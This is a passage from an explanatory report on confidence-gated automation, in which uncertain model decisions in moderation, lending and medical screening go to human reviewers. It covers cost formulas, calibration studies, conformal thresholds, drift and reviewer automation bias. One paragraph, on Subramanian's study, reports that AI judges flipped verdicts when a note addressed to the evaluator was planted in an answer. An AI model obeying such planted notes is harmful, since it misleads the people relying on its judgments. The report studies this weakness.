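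The second model was a simple linear one. Its inputs were the probability of the top answer, the margin, a measure of how widely the probability was spread, the stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" answers. It learned to estimate the probability that the language model was right, and the gate escalated cases where that estimate was too low. (Prompting the language models to reason step by step made matters worse, because it raised their confidence and harmed their calibration.)

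The researchers built each test set to contain exactly 150 wrong decisions among about 900. For GPT-4o mini, a gate on the raw probability sent 339 decisions (38%) to review and had a reported cost of $138, compared with $127 for no gate. The gate with the learned predictor sent 148 decisions to review and had a reported cost of $38, which looks like a 70% saving over no gate.

Most of that saving disappears when the costs are recalculated. With no gate, the 150 errors cost $127, or about $0.85 each. The study priced a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, or $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone should cost about $80, more than double the $38 reported for the whole process.

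The cause seems to be the cost formula. Let *e* be the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. The printed formula is:

Cost = *e* × (errors let through) + (*r* − *e*) × (errors caught) + *r* × (right decisions reviewed)

The formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. The first term includes *e* only for errors that get through, so catching an error already saves *e*, and the second term then subtracts *e* again. Under this formula, a perfect gate that reviewed only the 150 errors would cost about −$46, even though the 150 reviews cost money. Without the double counting, the cost is *e* for each error let through plus *r* for each review.

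The study does not list the number of errors each gate caught, but its costs and review counts imply it. The recalculation looks like this:

| GPT-4o mini | No gate | Raw probability | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 0 | 339 | 148 |
| Errors caught, out of 150 | 0 | about 102 | about 100 |
| Share of reviews that found an error | – | 30% | 68% |
| Cost as published | $127 | $138 | $38 |
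| Cost with each saving counted once | $127 | about $224 | about $123 |

The learned gate therefore saves about 3%, while the raw gate costs roughly three quarters more than no gate. At these prices, a gate breaks even only if 64% of its reviews find an error, and the learned predictor only just exceeds that rate. For the other six language models, the learned gate costs between about $128 and $164, which is more than no gate in every case. For one of them, Qwen3-14B, the learned gate costs about $147, compared with about $135 for the raw gate.

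These figures somewhat understate how well the gates can perform, because the researchers chose the thresholds to minimise the published cost. That cost credits each caught error twice, which makes it seem worthwhile to review any decision with more than a 32% chance of being wrong, when the correct figure is 64%. A gate tuned to a cost that credits each caught error once would review fewer decisions and should do better than the table suggests.

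A review is also very expensive here, at 64% of the cost of an error. The researchers based the cost of an error on the business a company would lose when customers left. If an error cost as much as 50 reviews, as a missed post did in the earlier worked example, both gates would cost about $45, far below the $127 for no gate. The raw gate's extra reviews would add little to the total.

The learned predictor still caught about as many of GPT-4o mini's errors as the raw probability did, with less than half the reviews. That is a large improvement for a platform whose reviewers are already busy. The predictor was less consistent on a second test with videos in 12 languages, where it raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

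Real traffic may also contain a smaller share of errors than the test set, where one decision in six was wrong. With twice as many correct decisions and the same number of errors, the learned gate would send about 96 correct decisions and 100 errors to review, so only 51% of the reviewed decisions would be errors.

### Models trained to return probabilities

In September 2026 a company called TypeSafe released Jev, which it calls a decision model. The user supplies a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev so that higher confidence would mean a better chance of being right. In one comparison, Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, against $12.18 for GPT-6. A model this cheap would be an ideal first stage for a gate if its scores were calibrated.

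Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev on 18 tasks of labelling text, using three as a pilot. On the typical task, 38% of items had a confidence of at least 0.9, and Jev was right on 81.5% of those. The result depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share right at a confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Identifying types of figurative language | 97.5% |
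| Identifying features of Indian English | 92.2% |
| Detecting changes in a word's meaning | 90.9% |
| Judging who has power in a conversation | 64.4% |
| Predicting toxicity in a conversation | 61.1% |
| Rating empathy in peer support | 38.3% |

On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9. It was right on 38.3% of those and on 37.1% of all items, so a gate at 0.9 would have automated most of the decisions and gotten most of those wrong. An operator could not have told from Jev's confidence that this task was different. All 19 language models in the study also did badly on it, but a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same kind of labels scored more than twice as high as any of them.

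The researchers predicted that Jev would be poorly calibrated on Indian English because they expected its training data to contain little of it, but Jev was best calibrated on that task. Even people who know the subject evidently find it hard to guess which tasks will have reliable scores.

Jev was also less well calibrated than the best language models were when stating their confidence. Its calibration error on the typical task was 0.157, compared with 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, though Jev was better calibrated than 16 of the 19 models. In *READY or Not*, Opus 5's stated confidence ranked the medical answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.68. The same model can give useful scores for one kind of question and weak ones for another.

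A tiny open model in Ibrahim and Zaki's study had a calibration error of 0.128, lower than Jev's, but its confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On the typical task, it gave almost no items a score of 0.9. It was similar to the invented model that gave all thousand posts the same estimate. A low calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that a supplier's model is suitable for confidence gating.

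Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, looked at which cases produce confident mistakes. They asked Jev to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Among pairs where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was more elaborately written, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. In a separate test, Jev judged longer answers with no reference text to check them against. It agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, close to chance, with an average confidence of 0.91.

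One remedy is to rescale the scores, for example by temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Li and colleagues fitted this number on a small set of cases for each of three benchmarks, then tested it on new cases. The probabilities improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two. Rescaling leaves the order of a yes-or-no model's confidence scores unchanged, so it could not fix a score like Jev's on the empathy task.

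In moderation, the person who wrote the text may also want a particular verdict. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models as judges of pairs of answers. A newer version of Jev had the lowest calibration error, 0.019, but 23% of its correct verdicts flipped when he added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse answer. The share was 49% for another decision model and zero for the most robust one. Ordinary calibration tests do not measure this weakness because their texts contain no such notes.

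### Where routing on confidence worked

Despite these failures, several gates built on Jev did well. Li and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance, then ran 1,610 new pairs of answers through a gate that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest, 31% of the pairs, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

Jev's mistakes in that study tended to have low confidence scores. Across three benchmarks, Jev was right on only 55% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6, and GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 that Jev got wrong. Where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, both models were right about 94% to 95% of the time, so paying for GPT-6 would have gained nothing.

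The saving shrinks when the questions are hard. In a live test on two harder sets of questions, the gate matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. Subramanian found a similar contrast with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model. On an instruction-following benchmark, a gate matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy while escalating 17% of cases. On a benchmark that required checking whether answers were correct, it escalated 60% and was still two points less accurate than Opus. A high escalation rate is the right response to a hard workload, and operators should be more concerned if a gate escalates very few hard cases.

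Ibrahim and Zaki got useful results from gating even though Jev's confident labels were often wrong. When they sent items scoring below 0.8 to Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy on the typical task came within half a point of Gemini's own, at 56% of the cost. A similar gate with Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than Haiku alone, at 27% of the cost, because Jev and Haiku made different mistakes. Doing about as well as the second model does not make the confident answers reliable, though, when that model is right only two times in three.

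The evidence on moderation is mixed. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and an open model, Laya, on five moderation benchmarks. Jev's confidence scores could support selective review on several benchmarks but were not consistently calibrated. Laya's scores were less useful for ranking errors. Jev was generally more accurate when it also received earlier decisions on similar posts, so a platform may gain more from supplying good precedents than from adjusting a confidence threshold.

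### Disagreement among people and the cost of being wrong

A score can also pick out the wrong kind of difficulty. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) audited a decision model on 142,658 human-labelled comments and distinguished two reasons to doubt a decision. People may disagree about the comment, as they often do about satire and coded language, or the automatic decision may carry a high expected loss even if most people would agree about the comment.

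In the worked example of the earlier cost formulas, the expected cost of an automatic decision peaks at an estimate of 0.17, but disagreement peaks at 0.50 if the estimate reflects the share of people who would call the comment harmful. Between those two points, disagreement rises while the expected cost falls, so a gate that selects disputed posts will rank cases in nearly the opposite order from one that selects costly posts. The audit concluded that no single confidence number can serve both purposes.

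A platform can find the disputed posts by splitting the judgment into several narrower questions and measuring how much the answers vary. It might ask separately whether a comment insults someone, whether it is a joke and whether it targets a protected group. Extra questions cost almost nothing with a decision model. In the audit, this method revealed disagreement that the model's confidence score had not shown, but only when the questions matched the reasons people disagreed. The method was unnecessary for a specialist toxicity model and the strongest language models.

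### Mistakes that several models share

No threshold on a model's confidence score can catch an error that has the highest possible score, but a second model might catch it by disagreeing. In Li and colleagues' data, Jev was right on 97.8% of the 2,332 items where its confidence was 1, which leaves about 50 apparent errors. With two exceptions, GPT-6 was right on the same items as Jev and wrong on the same items, so comparing the two models would have exposed almost none of the errors.

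Some of those errors were probably mistakes in the answer key. When a researcher re-examined 26 factual answers that both models had apparently misjudged, the evidence did not support the official label in 24 of them. So the true error rate among the most confident answers may be lower than 2.2%. Wrong labels do not explain all the errors, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language models. According to Li and colleagues, the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. A gate that started with Jev saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single model.

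This is relevant to Meta's plan to measure prevalence partly with AI tools. If Meta's models behave like the ones in these tests, a second model is least likely to flag the posts that an enforcement model passes with complete confidence.

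## What happens to a gate when conditions change?

Those tests all used fixed collections of cases. A working gate may use thresholds based on last year's cases, but the posts, loans and patients it now handles may be quite different. In the simplest kind of change, harmful cases become rarer or more common and everything else stays the same.

### A tenth of the harm

The gate for the thousand posts removes 57% of harmful posts and one in 300 harmless ones, so it is 171 times as likely to remove a harmful post as a harmless one. The odds that a removal is right are therefore 171 times the odds that a post is harmful. Precision fell from 95% to 63% in the earlier example because, at a prevalence of 1%, the odds that a post is harmful are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 171 gives only about 1.7 to 1.

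The table gives results for 10,000 posts. The thresholds, detection rates and false-alarm rates are the same in every row, and the reviewers make no errors.

| Prevalence | Posts removed | Precision | Reviews per harmful post found | Harmful share of posts let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,733 | 99% | 2 | 1 in 27 |
| 10% | 600 | 95% | 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 90 | 63% | 34 | 1 in 1,090 |
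| 0.1% | 39 | 15% | 334 | 1 in 10,990 |

False alarms and wasted reviews cause most of the damage in quiet periods. During a crisis, far more harm gets past the gate, even though its precision looks excellent.

If only prevalence has changed, an operator that knows the new figure can correct for it. A fall from 10% to 1% divides the odds of harm at every score by 11. A score of 0.90, which used to mean odds of 9 to 1, now means odds of 9 to 11, or a 45% chance that the post is harmful. For the thresholds to mark the same chances of harm as before, the operator has to raise the upper one from 0.90 to 0.99 and the lower one from 0.05 to 0.37.

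### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

An operator that sees its precision fall will probably raise the threshold. By Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem, raising it never lowers accuracy if and only if decisions in any band of scores are correct no more often than those above the band.

The decisions that pass at a threshold of 0.80 are those that pass at 0.90 plus those in the band between, so accuracy at 0.80 is a weighted average of the two groups' accuracies. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore lowers accuracy if the band is more accurate than the decisions above it, and otherwise keeps accuracy the same or raises it. The same argument works for any two thresholds.

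Suppose 800 decisions score above 0.90 and 95% of them are right, while 200 score between 0.80 and 0.90 and 98% of those are right. With a threshold of 0.80, all 1,000 are automated and 95.6% are right. Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers the accuracy of automated decisions to 95% and sends reviewers 200 cases containing only four errors.

A change in prevalence can create such an inversion if the gate uses one confidence threshold for both answers. After prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, a removal at 0.95 confidence is right 63% of the time, while a decision to leave a post up at 0.90 confidence is right 99% of the time. A gate set at 0.93 would automate the removal and send the much safer decision to a person. Separate thresholds for the two answers avoid this, because a change in prevalence alone does not change how posts rank by estimated probability of harm.

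### Missing data and missing context

Doku distinguishes two reasons for a wrong prediction. The model may have too little data about a case, such as a new customer or a rare diagnosis. Or it may have plenty of data but lack the context that now determines the outcome, such as a new policy or a change in someone's tastes. Counting past observations can detect only the first problem, and a long history may even make the model confident in a pattern that no longer holds.

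In the lending example, the newcomer at 8% is a case of missing data. An example of missing context is an applicant with 20 years of perfect repayments whose employer is about to close. The system would give that person one of its most confident approvals.

Doku tested the distinction on 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website. A model learned from earlier ratings and predicted 20,000 later ones. Its confidence score was the number of past ratings by the user or for the film, whichever was smaller. Doku then withheld the least confident predictions and measured the typical error, in stars, on the rest. The table compares this score with three alternatives.

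| Predictions withheld | Number of past ratings | Random choice | How recent the ratings are | Disagreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.023 | 1.028 | 1.021 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.034 | 1.025 | 1.017 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.018 | 1.001 |

When the gate used the number of past ratings to judge confidence, withholding the first 10% of predictions lowered the error because it removed those based on very little data. Withholding more raised the error, and at 25% it was higher than with no gate. Gating on disagreement among five versions of the model worked best. Doku also tested the model on users it had never seen, where missing data was the main problem. In that test, gating on the number of past ratings for the film lowered the error at every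 step, from 1.057 to 1.012.

All these effects are small. Withholding predictions at random gave errors between 1.024 and 1.028, so differences of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance. The rise from 1.021 to 1.035 is several times larger and harder to attribute to chance.

Doku also tried updating the thresholds on recent ratings, and reports that this made the average error slightly worse, at 1.032 compared with 1.028 for fixed thresholds. But the whole difference comes from the first of four blocks of ratings, which had no earlier block to learn from and so should have given the same result either way. In the other three, updating made almost no difference. That fits Doku's explanation that the problem was the ranking, which a new threshold doesn't change.

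A second model trained to predict large errors may also get worse as conditions change. Doku's version had an AUROC of 0.71 on its training data and 0.62 on later ratings. Some of that drop would have happened even if conditions had stayed the same, because models usually do better on the data they were trained on.

### Steady accuracy at low coverage

Doku's system assigned each of 10,000 encounters in hospital records to one of 12 care pathways. Its accuracy rose with every increase in the confidence threshold, as the theorem requires.

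| Threshold | Encounters decided automatically | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

A hospital with 100,000 encounters a month could automate about 3,000 of them at a threshold of 0.8, and about 210 of those would go down the wrong pathway. The 98.6% figure for the top row of scores is based on only about 90 encounters. A gate can therefore meet the theorem's condition and still be of little use, because the condition does not depend on how many cases reach an acceptable accuracy. The experiment also did not compare earlier patients with later ones, so it provides no evidence that the ranking would hold after a change in the hospital.

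The evidence on drift comes only from the film ratings, as Doku acknowledges, and none of the experiments ran on a live system. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) warns against relying on this dataset even for judging film recommendations. The website's recommendation software influenced which films people rated, which helps some models do better on it than they might elsewhere.

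Film ratings illustrate reasonably well why a count of past observations cannot detect a change in the world, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect will be in moderation, lending or care. Film fans do not change their tastes to defeat a model, whereas people who post abuse look for words that a filter will miss. In hospitals, some of the missing context is easy to supply because the scanner's make and model are usually stored with the image.

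### Thresholds with a guarantee

Even when conditions stay the same, luck affects the choice of a threshold. If an operator tries many thresholds on a labelled sample and keeps the lowest that meets its accuracy target, that threshold may have passed only because the sample happened to contain few errors above it. Two related methods add a margin to allow for this.

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the sample, then choose the least cautious threshold that keeps the average loss within the limit. For a gate, the loss could be 1 if the system decides a case alone and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 1%, the imaginary case brings the total to 1,000, of which at most 10 can be errors. The imaginary case counts as one error, so the operator picks the lowest threshold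 that produces at most nine automated errors on the labelled cases.

The guarantee that the next case has at most a 1% chance of becoming an automated error relies on *exchangeability*, which here means that the new case could equally well have been any one of the 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds even if the model is bad. A bad model leads to a threshold that sends nearly everything to review.

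This limit applies to all cases, including those that people decide. If the gate automates only a fifth of them, a 1% limit allows 5% of the automated decisions to be wrong. Most operators would rather limit the selective error, which is the error rate among automated decisions, but the method requires a loss that never rises when the threshold does, and the theorem shows that selective error can. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement the actual loss can come close to the worst possible. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those where adding or removing one labelled case hardly changes the result.

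The other method, from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), handles selective error directly. It tests thresholds in order, starting with the highest. For each one, it calculates the probability that the sample would contain so few errors if the true selective error were at the limit. If that probability is below a chosen level, say 5%, the threshold passes. The method stops at the first failure, and the last threshold that passed can be used.

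Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%. Above a threshold of 0.99, there are 6 errors in 300 decisions. If the true error rate were 5%, a result this good would occur less than 1% of the time, so 0.99 passes. Above 0.97, there are 14 errors in 400 decisions. That is an error rate of 3.5%, but a true rate of 5% would produce a result this good about one time in ten, so 0.97 fails. The risk of a mistake does not add up across thresholds, because the procedure can only go wrong by passing the first threshold it tests whose true error rate is above 5%.

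A small sample with few errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Even with no errors, the method needs a sample of 59 automated decisions to support an error-rate limit of 5%, and 299 to support a limit of 1%.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured the effect of the margin. They tested the decision models Jev and Laya, mostly on short requests to a voice assistant, and drew thousands of calibration samples for each test. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration sample failed in more than 5% of samples in 147 of 190 tests, while Learn then Test failed in at most 5% of samples in all 190. For Jev on Portuguese requests with a target of 99%, choosing the lowest threshold automated 848 of every 1,000 decisions and missed the target in 39% of samples, compared with 338 decisions and 1.4% of samples for Learn then Test.

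### An average over cases

Neither method guarantees anything about an individual decision. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee from conformal risk control is also an average over the calibration samples that the operator might have drawn. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp that the software missed. Across 1,000 repetitions, the missed share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many repetitions exceeded the limit.

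Learn then Test sets a stricter requirement, that at least 95% of samples lead to an acceptable threshold. It still averages errors over all the cases above that threshold, so a platform could meet a 1% limit while making serious mistakes in a language that few of its users write.

Both guarantees no longer hold when live cases differ from the calibration sample. Suppose a platform has limited automated errors to 1%, and then 5% of its posts are of a kind not in the sample. If the system misjudges all of them with high confidence, its error rate rises to almost 6%.

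An operator can sometimes repair the guarantee by giving more weight to the cases in the sample that resemble those that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works if the operator knows the correct weights and the relation between inputs and right answers has not changed. A platform could use reweighting when the mix of languages shifts. Reweighting fails when the same words have taken on a new meaning, or when the sample has no examples of the new kind of case.

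A small drop in accuracy can make a gate miss its target. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy on the decisions it kept. They then applied the threshold to 51 other languages and regional versions, and Jev met the target in eight. In English, Jev was right on 96.2% of the decisions it kept, so it could lose only about 1.2 points before failing. It met the target wherever its accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less and failed everywhere else. Its calibration error stayed at or below 0.030 in every language, so checking that error would not have revealed the failures.

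Ordinary typing mistakes had a similar effect. When Brom and Weigang added typing errors to 10% of words, along with other untidiness, Jev's accuracy on English requests fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. But thresholds chosen on clean text with a rule similar to Learn then Test missed the 95% target in 75% of samples.

They also tested whether resetting the threshold helps, using Laya on streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. In one stream new topics appeared, and in the other some labels swapped meanings. With a fixed model and threshold, 94% of later batches in the first stream and 96% in the second fell below the 95% target. Resetting the threshold with Learn then Test after every 500 requests reduced these shares to 37% and 21%. Retraining the model every 3,000 requests instead left 83% and 62% of batches below the target.

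Doku updated thresholds and saw no improvement, but the comparison measured errors with a fixed 15% of cases withheld, and moving a threshold barely changes which 15% those are. In Brom and Weigang's test, the gate could send more requests to people, who had to label 302 of every 1,000 in the first stream and 572 in the second. Resetting a threshold can limit the damage from a worse ranking, but it lowers coverage.

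### A new scanner

Before a trial run in 2023, researchers set the threshold for Google's breast screening software using British mammograms from around 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the software then flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another. The first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The software still ranked scans as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but its scores had shifted upwards. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software's results did not affect care during the trial, so nobody was called back unnecessarily.

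Newer equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the same threshold flagged 10.9% of scans from a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner and 6.3% of those from an earlier model.

A change of scanner can also push scores down, which is more dangerous. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied another company's software to 22,673 Swiss mammograms in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. The same threshold flagged 23.5% of scans from Siemens machines and 5.0% of scans from Philips machines. If the programme had cleared every scan below that threshold, it would have missed 2 of the 62 cancers that screening found on the Siemens machines and 12 of the 33 on the Philips machines.

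A separate threshold for each device reduced the Philips misses to eight but raised the Siemens misses to four. Blum and colleagues concluded that some devices might be unsuitable for the software altogether. The Philips figures are based on few cancers, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same scans, so results on new patients could be worse.

The same scanner may produce different images after someone changes its settings. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) checked British machines for such differences because software may work less well on images processed differently from its training data.

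### A recession

After the financial crisis, American lenders became stricter, and the default rate among borrowers with low credit scores fell. But a borrower with the same characteristics was more likely to default than before the crisis. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) separates the two effects. For borrowers with a FICO score below 706 in 2010, a model from before the crisis predicted a default rate of 2.4%, and the actual rate was 2.77%. The model underestimated defaults, but a lender that looked only at the falling default rate would have thought the model overestimated them.

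The actual rate was about 15% higher than the prediction. An error of this size matters most near a cut-off. If it applied to the applicant with a predicted risk of 8% in the earlier lending example, the true risk would be 9.2%, and approving the loan would lose about £9 on average instead of earning £72.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that a model can rank applicants almost as before while the default rate at each score changes. This may happen in a recession. A new threshold is then the right repair, as it was for the British software. But the screening team could see within days that the software was flagging too many women, whereas a lender has to wait for borrowers to miss payments.

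### New slang

In moderation, the ranking itself can fail. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how people invent slurs that detection tools miss, while existing words change meaning, which can cause false alarms. *HALTT* (2026) reports that studies consistently find hate-speech classifiers do much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

*Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on posts from 2017 to 2022. Over that period, most models' F1 scores fell for identifying hateful posts and rose for identifying harmless ones. F1 scores depend on prevalence, so if hateful posts made up a smaller share of the later samples, the scores would have moved in these directions even if the models had recognised each kind of post equally well throughout.

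A gate can still miss a new slur entirely. If the model treats the slur as an ordinary word, it may give the post a 0.01 probability of being harmful, and the post passes without review. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also send reviewers a huge number of harmless posts. The platform needs examples of the new usage, but the gate will not select them for review, so the platform depends on users to report them.

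## Do reviewers catch what the gate sends them?

Even when the gate selects the right cases, reviewers still have to judge them correctly. Their accuracy in ordinary work is a poor guide to their accuracy on these cases, because the gate removes the easy ones, changes the mix of good and bad, and often shows reviewers the model's verdict. It also keeps sending cases when no reviewer is free to read them.

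### Harder cases in a different mix

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a gate for a model that judged whether photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model was right on 97.2% of pictures and a typical volunteer on 96.1%. The gate sent the most doubtful 1% to people.

The team then showed 80 deferred pictures to 198 people recruited online. Without any information from the model, the recruits were right 58.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An operator that relied on the volunteers' 96.1% accuracy would expect about four mistakes in every 100 deferred pictures and get more than 40. This comparison is a little unfair, because the recruits were not the original volunteers and the team chose the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half.

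More worryingly, people and the model tended to fail on the same pictures. A distant animal in long grass, for example, is hard for both to see. When people could not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. They therefore did about as well as chance on the errors that review is supposed to correct.

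The share of harmful posts also affects how often a reviewer's removals are right. In the first example, 10% of the thousand posts were harmful, but in the review band the share was 25%. If a reviewer misses 20% of harmful posts and wrongly removes 10% of harmless ones, 47% of her removals would be right among unsorted posts. In the review band, 73% would be right, even though her error rates are the same.

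A reviewer who keeps seeing bad cases may start to suspect the next one, which may change her error rates. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports an experiment designed around this concern. Radiologists read mammograms from a set in which half the women had cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in normal screening. They read the set without software and then, after a six-week break, with it. An operator has the same reason to measure its reviewers' error rates on the cases the gate sends them.

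### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

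| Radiologists' experience | Share rated correctly, correct suggestion | Share rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, but they probably overstate what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and its error rate was artificial. The figures also compare good suggestions with bad ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

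Experience seemed to give more protection in another study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the software had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers gave those scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Nine readers are too few to show that experience gives full protection.

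Training is not a reliable defence either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

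The design of the review screen can add to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. In many review tools, agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written reason. An operator could ask for a reason either way.

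Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about inattentive staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

### What should the reviewer see?

Bondi and colleagues showed each person some pictures with the model's prediction and some without. They also varied whether a message said the model had deferred. The figures in the right-hand column below are approximate because they come from averages reported in the study.

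| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing about the deferral made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder.

Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases (8.7 divided by 13.8). In this experiment it was right on 50%. In the review band of the thousand posts, the machine would have been right on 111 of 140, or 79%, so showing its prediction might help there. The break-even point will differ between tasks, and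 the researchers do not expect their results to hold for every dataset or group of reviewers.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran a similar test with people who do the job for a living. They recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, with an average of 12 years' experience. Each made 50 decisions on real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew, and earned $0.10 for every correct one. A model trained on 300,000 applicants supplied the advice. Everyone made ten decisions in each of five conditions:

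| What the specialist saw besides the application | Share of decisions correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The yes-or-no signal at 50 contains less information than the full score, yet the specialists did better with it and decided about 7% faster. With the full score, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the file. A plain "yes" led more of them to accept the model's view when it was only moderately favourable. The cut-off has to be right, though, since the signals at 30 and 70 were no better than having no signal. The right cut-off was 50 because approving a bad loan and refusing a good one cost the specialists the same. For the lender in the earlier example, the right cut-off would be a repayment probability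 of about 91%.

The model alone would have been right on 82% of the applications, so the specialists made its results worse in every condition. By design, they had no useful information that the model lacked. The applications were also a random sample, but a gate would send reviewers only those near the cut-off, where a yes-or-no signal is much less reliable.

The model was right half the time on the wildlife pictures and 82% of the time on the loans, which helps to explain why its predictions were harmful in the wildlife experiment and helpful in the loan experiment. Before showing reviewers the model's prediction, an operator should find out how often it is right *within the review band*.

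### Are people and models better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

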